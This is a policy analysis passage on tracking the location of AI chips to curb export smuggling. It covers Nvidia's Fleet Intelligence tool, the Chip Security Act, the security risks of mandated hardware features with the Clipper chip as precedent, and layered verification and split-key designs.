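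Even a perfectly accurate location wouldn't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents accelerators in Malaysia over the internet, the chips will pass every location check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the related objection that a chip's location means little without information about the system around it. This is a serious gap, but lawmakers can address remote rental separately. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent large quantities of chips that they weren't allowed to buy.

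Location verification doesn't reveal what a chip is computing. Supporters see this as an advantage because customers can prove where their accelerators are without exposing their data. But it means location verification would not be enough to enforce an agreement that limited training runs. Such an agreement would need mechanisms that record or limit how chips are used, which are less mature.

### Alternatives to signal delay

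Satellite positioning is more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that they are also easier to fake. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a looser check, in which machines confirm that their usual neighbours are still there. A smuggler would have to move the whole group together to pass this check, but some smugglers already ship thousands of accelerators at once, straight into a data centre.

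CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) compares these methods with inspections in person, by video and by post, and with inventory software. By its standards, a good method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only signal delay and physical inspections currently meet all four standards.

He and his colleagues then simulated the cost of both in more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. Because this held in every scenario, the result doesn't depend on one doubtful assumption about costs, though a simulation can't establish how clever real smugglers will be. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up suspicious cases. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that its supporters have paid too little attention to.

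### Prototypes and costs

Researchers have demonstrated the delay method on Nvidia H100s, using ordinary servers from Google's cloud as landmarks. This shows that existing chips can take part without new circuits. Because the participants were willing, the test provides little evidence of how well the system would work with an owner who had something to hide.

Google may have gone further with its own equipment. It already tracks the location of its TPUs and other AI chips in its data centres for security, according to two people with direct knowledge of its operations cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Google didn't respond to the report. If the two sources are right, tracking works on a large scale and on accelerators other than Nvidia's. But an export authority lacks the control that Google has over its buildings, network and chips.

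The cost is small by the industry's standards, although the published estimates are hard to reconcile. IAPS thought a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to Transformer, the same institute estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Nvidia's data centre business takes in $12.5 million about every 15 minutes. Borrowing existing cloud servers, as in the H100 demonstration, might explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

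In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer who now works on chip security, said he didn't think the firmware would be "that much work" for Nvidia either, because the chips already have the hardware they need to communicate.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers use it to see their accelerators around the world on one screen, watch for faults, and check cryptographically that the chips are genuine and unaltered. It is free and open source, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

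On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out accelerators, known as "neoclouds". These companies would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia said it would also keep sending people to check customers' sites.

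This is the best real example of the benefit of a dominant vendor. Nvidia could change the terms for a whole class of customers in many countries without waiting for a law. The announcement was hardly spontaneous, though, since it came three days before Jensen Huang was due to answer senators' questions about smuggling.

Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, what happens to a company that refuses, or whether BIS will receive any of the data outside an audit. Voltgrid News notes that the 100,000 figure can't be converted into a share of Nvidia's chips because the company gave no total. But sales estimates put that total at more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the tool would cover at most about 2% of them, even if each covered GPU counted as three H100s. The estimated number of chips smuggled into China in two years is more than four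 times the number the tool covers.

Older chips are another problem. Voltgrid News reports, at second hand, that Nvidia supports attestation in Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. If so, the tool provides no signed proof of identity for H100s and H200s, many of which are still in use. The limit seems to be in the tool rather than the chips, since the H100 has its own identity key and researchers have used it for location tests. Nvidia might therefore be able to add support for these chips with new software.

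The requirement also applies to a fairly small share of the market. Five American companies and all the Chinese ones owned more than three-quarters of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the rest includes the American neoclouds, which are exempt. Still, the foreign neoclouds are a sensible place to start. McGuire's December 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities are investigating over suspected smuggling to China. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other companies.

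A vendor's refusal to sell to a buyer does not stop its customers from selling to that buyer, and an accelerator often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before anyone uses it. A location check stays with the chip through those sales. It would have been useful in a case like Megaspeed's if someone outside Megaspeed had been reading the results.

Under Nvidia's plan, the neocloud collects evidence about itself with a tool from Nvidia, which profits from selling to it. CSET instead recommends that an independent organisation approved by BIS run the landmark servers and that a single body keep a list of where every chip is supposed to be. Nvidia's dominance makes this list easier to compile, because most of it can start from one company's sales records.

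### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a legal requirement since before Fleet Intelligence existed. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. The bill covers chips based on their export classification, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains, so it would apply to AMD's accelerators as well as Nvidia's.

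The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, quotes the main provisions in a critical reading, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that companies export. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has diverted the chip. Companies would also have to tell BIS when a check fails or when they find signs of tampering.

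The Act's term "mechanism" is broad enough to include periodic visits by auditors and certain company certifications, as well as signal delay. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the Act might lead to more inspections without adding a new feature to any chip.

This flexibility helps operators who cut a training cluster off from the internet, which is good protection against a tampered update. Such a cluster can't answer signals from a landmark server, but its operator could accept an inspection instead. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits may be predictable, which would give a smuggler time to move chips back before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by making some visits at short notice.

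The committee also gave the government more time. The 2025 version required the basic mechanisms within 180 days and a study of stronger ones within a year. The newer version allows a year for the basic mechanisms and two for the study. The department would then have up to two more years to require the stronger mechanisms, and could decide not to. Rehman calculates that they might not be compulsory until about four years after the Act passes, when many of today's accelerators will be near the end of their working lives.

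According to the CAIS Action Fund, the text also states that nothing in it requires features that hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. This excludes most of the RAND proposals. Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, wants to go further. In 2025 he favoured preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, and he plans a new bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

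By early December 2026 Congress had not passed the Act. Lawmakers were negotiating whether to put it in the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt* (2026) describes the Act as one of at least four chip export bills that members were promoting after the reports about Huang. McGuire expected Congress to approve three export measures by the end of the year, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months.

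### What the industry says is possible

The chip companies have mostly opposed the bill. In July 2025 trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

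Foster said in November 2026, however, that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. He summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

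Foster is campaigning for the bill, so his word alone isn't enough to show that location checks are feasible. But Nvidia had already acknowledged publicly that it could develop a system to send "limited telemetry", including a chip's location. Eighteen days after Foster's interview, the company made a location tool compulsory for some customers. It is now hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. They are still untested against a determined smuggler, and a trial on cooperative customers won't change that.

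The other objection is that foreign governments might distrust chips that send information to the US government and buy from Huawei instead. Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips in 2025, and the company replied that the chips contained no kill switches or backdoors. Supporters of the Act answer that without a way to check, the United States will restrict exports to whole regions, which also drives customers away.

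A little evidence for the supporters' view comes from a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts told Martin that the new export rules put customers who had already passed screening through another layer of compliance. He didn't yet know whether this would slow business, but he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval. This is only one salesman's reaction, but it suggests that tracking can be worth something to a buyer if it makes a licence easier to get.

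### How much of the benefit comes from monoculture?

The amount of computing that a feature covers depends on three numbers:

coverage = vendor's share × fraction of its chips with the feature × fraction of those whose owners comply

Nvidia chips provide about 65% of the world's installed AI computing power. Suppose half of them can support a location check and the owners of 80% of those comply. The check would then cover 0.65 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 26%, of the world's AI computing power. The next table changes one assumption at a time. The numbers are invented, except for Nvidia's 65% and the rough 95% for all American vendors.

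| | Share | Chips with the feature | Compliance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia acts alone | 65% | 50% | 80% | 26% |
| Nvidia acts alone, with the feature on more chips | 65% | 75% | 80% | 39% |
| A law binds all American vendors | 95% | 50% | 80% | 38% |
| One vendor acts alone in a market of four equals | 25% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| A law binds all four equal vendors | 100% | 50% | 80% | 40% |

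When a vendor acts alone, coverage depends heavily on its market share, falling from 26% to 10% if it has only a quarter of the market. Market share makes no difference to the calculation if a law binds every vendor. Monoculture is therefore mainly a substitute for legislation, and is most valuable while Congress is still debating it.

Even then, Nvidia could gain as much by supporting older chips as lawmakers could by adding every other American vendor. The real figures are probably much lower than 26% for now, because Fleet Intelligence covers at most about 2% of Nvidia's chips.

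Nvidia's share of the chips that could be smuggled must be higher than its 65% share of world computing power. Nvidia sells to almost anyone the law allows, while smugglers can't buy the accelerators that Google and Amazon keep for their own data centres. Nvidia's cooperation is therefore more useful for export controls than its share of computing power suggests. An agreement to limit training, however, would have to include Google's TPUs whether or not anyone can smuggle them.

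### When the wrong people comply

The formula treats compliance as random, but the owners with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse. Suppose 100 companies buy accelerators and five of them send the chips to China. Eighty companies report where their chips are, and 20, including all five smugglers, don't. Coverage is 80%, but the system has located none of the smuggled chips.

Narrowing the list to 20 companies still helps. An inspector who picks at random from the full list has a 5% chance of visiting a smuggler, compared with 25% when picking from the 20. Fist made this argument to Reuters in 2025. He said that BIS had no idea which exported chips to investigate, and that location checks would at least identify the ones that had probably not been diverted.

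The inspector can only do this with a list of all 100 buyers, because otherwise a company that never reports would go unnoticed. IAPS therefore wanted to combine location checks with a central registry of chips, and the Chip Security Act would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep one. A registry may help enforcement more than raising coverage by a few percentage points.

### One vendor or a law for several

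A law has to cover vendors with different firmware, keys and attestation formats, but the extra cost would be modest. If five vendors each had to spend $1 million on a location check, the $5 million total would be trivial for companies of this size, and they could share the landmark servers. Google has probably done some of the work already. Nvidia's dominance mostly saves time and negotiation, because officials can settle the technical details with one company.

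Needing only one company's agreement is also a weakness. Nvidia avoided endorsing the Act for a year and a half, and during that time no other vendor was large enough to make a voluntary scheme worthwhile. Nvidia can also withdraw a feature it introduced voluntarily, or apply it loosely to a good customer. A legal requirement is harder to drop, and a vendor that obeys it doesn't have to worry that an American rival will attract customers by leaving the feature out.

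When several vendors sell accelerators, smugglers can choose a brand whose check is easier to evade, provided its chips are good enough for the job. A law would need to set a minimum standard for every vendor's check, and somebody would have to test each one against it.

Another approach would be to research features that don't depend on any vendor's keys. An owner with physical access to a GPU might be able to extract its key, so Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), identified individual GPUs by small physical differences in the hardware. They recognised up to 100% of the GPUs in small tests. The method is far from ready for use, because distinguishing a few chips in a laboratory is much easier than distinguishing several million.

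### Acting at the chip factory

TSMC supplies Nvidia and nearly all of its rivals, so it is a more complete point of control than Nvidia. CSIS puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at over 90% as of 2023. A government that could set conditions on TSMC could apply them to nearly every new accelerator.

But TSMC can do much less with each chip. It builds circuits its customers design and doesn't write their firmware, so it can't add a location check on its own. It can turn away a suspicious customer or refuse to make designs that lack a required feature. It could also report how many chips it made for each company, which would help an authority find gaps in a registry. TSMC can't track chips after they leave the factory, and it can't change the millions already in service.

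Screening customers has also proved difficult. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued rules restoring limits meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. McGuire writes that the Biden administration had introduced those limits but that officials hadn't fully enforced them.

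Factory controls and location checks work best on different parts of the problem. Factory controls can help keep a Chinese company from getting its own design made abroad, while location checks can help find Nvidia chips that were bought legally and then moved. Neither covers Huawei accelerators made inside China, which would be outside any American scheme even if every other vendor took part.

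## Security analyses: oversight that depends on the hardware it oversees

A government that checks accelerators through Nvidia's keys and firmware has to assume that both are secure. If an intruder controlled them, an accelerator could leak a model's weights or run a forbidden training job and still send a signed report that nothing was wrong.

### From the chip to the regulator

An accelerator signs its attestation with its permanent key, and Nvidia's certificate confirms that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. A verification service then checks the signature and compares the reported firmware with Nvidia's list of approved versions. The regulator usually sees only the result. Someone who compromised any of these steps might be able to make a false report look genuine.

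| Link | What a compromise would affect | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Chip key | Reports from one accelerator | Stop trusting that chip |
| Firmware | Reports from every accelerator with the flawed version | Install a new version, unless the fault is in the circuits |
| Vendor's certificate key | Reports from every accelerator that depends on it | Issue new certificates and work out which old ones are genuine |
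| Verification service | Every result it gives | Move to another service and repeat the checks |

Adding checks helps little if they all depend on the same component, just as adding platforms helps little against a flaw in a layer they share. If independent checks of a chip's identity, location and firmware each had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing together would be 0.1%. If all three instead relied on one vendor key with a 2% chance of compromise, and a compromised key would defeat them all, that chance would rise to about 2.1%.

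CSIS raised a similar objection to the 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, which didn't specify how to verify a chip's location if the secure part of the chip was compromised. Measuring signal delay can't solve this problem, because it works only while the chip's key is secret.

The risk of such a compromise depends on how well vendors protect their chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence and interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They concluded that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to withstand attacks by a determined state. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly got past the hardware protections of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology.

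Protections can improve, though. Breaking an iPhone's secure boot was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update. Flaws in an accelerator's circuits are a greater difficulty because nobody can repair them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Reporting features and disabling features

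An intruder who took over a location-reporting system could locate accelerators, hide smuggled ones, or send inspectors after false alarms. That could be serious for a military site, but the chips would keep working. A log of how a company uses its chips is more sensitive than a location, since it might reveal what the company is training.

A feature that can stop a chip could do far more damage. If half of the 13 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 needed a licence, and an intruder stopped that half for a day, the lost computing time alone would be worth about $470 million, at an assumed $3 an hour each. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, points out that people could die if the chips supported health care or critical infrastructure without a backup.

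No intruder is necessary for this to happen, because accelerators would also stop if the licensing service broke down for long enough.

Baker and colleagues describe a design between the two. The country under inspection would keep a few chips that could approve licences for its other chips, and inspectors would monitor all communication with these approving chips. The inspectors would know about every licence but couldn't refuse one. Sabotaging the approving chips could still stop the others, so the country would need spares in secure storage.

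The distinction between reporting and disabling also depends on future decisions. If the hardware allowed it, a vendor could use new firmware to turn a reporting feature into a disabling one, and Representative Foster already plans a bill that would require licences. A customer who accepts location checks today might reasonably worry that the next government could demand more.

### The case against mandated access

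Governments and security engineers had a similar argument in the 1990s. In April 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt phone calls. The government split a copy of each chip's key between two agencies. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt a suspect's calls.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in Clipper that let users keep its strong encryption while blocking police access. NIST (1994), the government's standards institute, replied that the technology had met its "basic design objective" and that nobody had to use it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the flaw as one that allowed "unauthorized access" through the backdoor, which is nearly the opposite of what Blaze found.

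The flaw is therefore a closer precedent for chip governance than its critics suggest, because a smuggler also wants an accelerator that works normally while the check on it fails. Blaze recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that critics had asked from the start why criminals would use a system the government had promised it could decrypt.

Only one commercial phone included the chip, and the proposal was dead by 1996, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. In 2000, the American government gave up its wider effort to obtain copies of encryption keys.

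When police forces renewed their demands for access, fifteen security specialists, including Schneier, raised three general technical objections in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Police access would reverse good practices, such as deleting keys immediately after use. It would make systems more complicated, and every new feature can interact with others to create flaws. It would also concentrate valuable keys in a few places, where a single theft could expose everyone.

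The first objection hardly applies to location checks, which don't require anyone to keep the keys to a customer's data, but the other two do. A mandatory feature adds code to millions of chips, and a thief who stole the keys behind it would gain whatever power the government had over all of them. Abelson and colleagues mention that Chinese hackers broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which of their agents were under suspicion. A list of every accelerator's location and owner could attract similar attacks.

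Their political objection may be harder to answer. If the United States can require access, so can Britain and China, and a company that sells in all three has to decide whose orders to obey. If an accelerator had a disabling feature, its vendor would face the same choice among all the governments with power over it.

Nvidia made a broader version of the case in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025. The company called built-in controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It noted that hospital scanners and air traffic systems use its GPUs. A flaw in a mandatory hardware feature would be permanent, and no customer could remove it.

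These arguments make a strong case against remote disabling. The feature would have to be in every chip to be effective, so one flaw or stolen key could stop them all, including those in hospitals and government agencies. Smugglers would have a strong incentive to bypass it, so it could expose the public to this risk without stopping smuggling.

### How supporters reply

The CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check has none of the powers Nvidia warned about. It says the check couldn't slow or stop a chip or read its data, and could use the channels that already carry attestation. Nvidia wrote that optional software "controlled by the user" was not a backdoor. But IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia's new location tool is no longer optional for foreign neoclouds. Nvidia has therefore departed from its own standard for an acceptable feature.

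Nvidia already holds the keys that sign its firmware. An intruder who controlled those keys could do much more damage than one who could read location reports, so a reporting feature adds little to the worst case. But it adds another network connection, which some closed clusters avoid.

This reply is a much weaker defence of features that can disable an accelerator. An operator can test new firmware on a few machines before installing it everywhere, which offers some protection even from a compromised vendor. The operator has no such choice with an accelerator whose licence expires, because it stops working unless somebody renews the licence.

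Supporters also point to the wording of the Chip Security Act. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). Besides the clause on kill switches, the amendment states that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. Under the amendment, location checks wouldn't have to involve physical changes to the hardware.

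The CAIS Action Fund overstates the effect of this sort of wording by calling it a ban. The wording does not direct the department to require a feature, but it does not forbid the department from requiring one, and the amendment leaves the department's other enforcement powers in place. The group also says that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report, but Huizenga's version would let the department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip.

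The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries that the same mechanism would end up in American and allied systems. Huizenga's version exempts chips in the United States, but Nvidia might find it simpler to ship the same firmware everywhere. American companies would then avoid the paperwork but still have the code on their accelerators.

### China's summons

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market. According to TRT World, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely, but no tests of its own.

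Fortune (2025) reports that Chinese officials told Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over relevant documents. Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law. It was still an effective public warning to buyers. Congress hadn't passed the Chip Security Act, so no law required the feature that was already causing Nvidia political trouble.

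In January 2026 China let three of its largest technology companies buy Nvidia's H200, according to a Reuters report that the Washington Examiner relayed. The H200 raises the same questions about firmware. Beijing would be unlikely to have approved the purchases if it had been certain that Nvidia's chips contained a kill switch. It was probably also weighing its companies' need for computing power against its wish to support Chinese chip makers.

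### Could governance erode Nvidia's dominance?

Nvidia later forecast no data-centre accelerator revenue from China, but distrust is only one possible reason, since American export rules and China's support for Huawei also reduce sales. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December congressional leaders secured the last approval needed to add three chip-export bills, including the ban on Blackwell sales to China, to the defence bill. Nvidia's sales in China are therefore weak evidence of how a buyer with a free choice would react to location checks.

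CSIS warns that customers elsewhere might turn to vendors in Europe or Israel that seem more neutral. It draws a comparison with the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of American control over its software. But cost was also a reason, and no European or Israeli accelerator vendor is close to Nvidia's size.

*A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the Clipper chip policy ended mainly because the industry persuaded the government that it would limit American companies' growth abroad. That shows the argument was politically powerful, but the chip was used in only one phone, so it too is weak evidence of how many customers would have left.

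So far, Nvidia's overall sales show no sign of a boycott. Its data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, despite the public dispute with China. But buyers were competing for scarce chips and few of them faced mandatory checks, so these sales don't yet show how buyers would respond if checks were widely required and chips were easier to get.

The checks would still serve their purpose even if Nvidia lost some customers because of them. In the earlier example, a location check by Nvidia alone covered 26% of the world's AI computing power. If the requirement cut Nvidia's share from 65% to 55%, coverage would fall to 22%.

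Where the customers go matters more. An American law would still cover those who switched to AMD, but a rule that Nvidia imposed alone would not. Neither would cover customers who switched to Huawei. Huizenga's version would require a yearly review of foreign competitors and let the government waive the rules if they placed an undue burden on American companies and the government had no adequate alternative.

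Using Nvidia's dominance for governance could erode that dominance, especially if Nvidia acts alone. But if Nvidia's market share shrank, a flaw in its driver would affect fewer systems.

### Checks that don't rely on the chip

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for an international agreement, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. One uses the security features inside the accelerators. Two use separate equipment, one with devices that sample the traffic between chips and the other with sensors that measure things like electricity use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

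Suppose chip reports catch 90% of violations, traffic monitors 70% and whistleblowers 50%, each independently of the others. Then 1.5% of violations escape all three. If someone compromises the chips' root of trust, the chip reports become useless, but the other two still catch 85% of violations.

That protection depends on the layers failing independently. If the traffic monitors were built into Nvidia's network cards and failed at the same time as the chip reports, whistleblowers would be the only layer left and half of all violations would go undetected.

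Separate monitors can't read encrypted traffic without the keys, and Nvidia's newer accelerators can encrypt the links between chips to protect customers. The monitors' power measurements are imprecise, so a company could hide a small job within the margin of error. Monitoring every accelerator closely this way might take millions of devices, most of which nobody has yet designed or tested.

Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a large secret project would once have needed many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection will weaken as AI does more of the work.

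With a mixed fleet, inspectors could also check a declared training run by repeating random segments of it on trusted chips from another vendor. If a company had falsified 5% of the segments, a random sample of 100 would have only a 0.6% chance of including none of them. However, converting the code takes work, and different chips round numbers differently, so inspectors would have to accept small discrepancies. They would also need other tests to detect results that a company had invented to pass the comparison.

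Without such comparisons, a mixed fleet makes oversight harder, because a company can run a forbidden job on the chips with the least reliable attestation.

### Splitting the keys

Several organisations could share control of the keys that approve firmware or licences. Suppose each of five organisations has an independent 5% chance of having its key stolen. If approval requires signatures from any three of them, the chance that thieves can forge an approval is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key.

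Requiring all five signatures would protect even better against theft, but it would let any one organisation block an update. If each has a 10% chance of refusing or being unavailable, an update fails 41% of the time under that rule, compared with 0.9% when three signatures are enough. Operators already wait too long for urgent security fixes, so the stricter rule could leave them more exposed.

Abelson and colleagues considered split keys impractical for police access because investigators wanted data quickly. Split keys are more workable for chip controls, since an export authority can usually wait a day before acting against a suspicious chip. The key holders also have to be independent. The two agencies that held Clipper's keys both belonged to the American government, so a foreign customer would have had little reason to trust them.

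Split keys make the most sense for features that can disable a chip, where one person's mistake or betrayal would do the most damage. They don't protect against a firmware flaw if the key holders approve the firmware and none of them noticed the flaw.

### Auditing the firmware

Outside auditors might notice such a flaw, but experts told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely hire leading security laboratories to test their products. At the time, Nvidia had no standing programme to pay outsiders who found flaws, and other companies seldom offered more than $100,000 even for critical ones. A government that intends to rely on a vendor's firmware could require regular testing.

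The auditors would need to build the firmware from the source code themselves and check that the result matched the file Nvidia had signed. Otherwise they might approve one program while customers ran another. A public list of every signed version would help customers notice if a vendor sent some of them a different version, as Crypto AG did with its machines. Nvidia releases new firmware several times a year, so a single audit would soon be out of date.

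### Open roots of trust

Hardware is easier to audit when its design is public. Google and the British organisation lowRISC started OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip, in 2019. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open root of trust that companies can build into their processors and accelerators. One expert told Baker and colleagues about a laboratory that does 90% of its security testing on open hardware, because it is easier to study and its makers are more willing to fix what the testers find.

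But a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors could scan a sample of finished chips and compare them with the design, though Baker and colleagues list doing this reliably as an unsolved problem. An open design also doesn't change who holds the signing keys, so Nvidia could use a root of trust that anyone may examine and still decide alone which firmware its chips accept.

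If many vendors adopt the same root of trust, it becomes a monoculture too. In 2023 the security company Quarkslab disclosed two flaws in the reference code for Trusted Platform Modules, which protect keys in most PCs. Several suppliers had based products on that code. Someone who already had access to a computer might have been able to crash the module or reach protected data. The industry group behind the code fixed the flaws, but each supplier still had to update its products.

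Whether a shared design is worth this risk depends on which harm matters more. In the earlier model of four independent platforms, there was a 34% chance that at least one had a flaw and a 0.01% chance that all four did. If the four vendors instead share a carefully tested root of trust with a 2% chance of a flaw, both figures become 2% for that component. Smugglers would be much less likely to find a brand with unreliable attestation, but a flaw affecting all four brands at once would be 200 times as likely. A regulator that mainly fears smuggling should prefer the shared design, as long as it keeps at least one check that doesn't depend on it.
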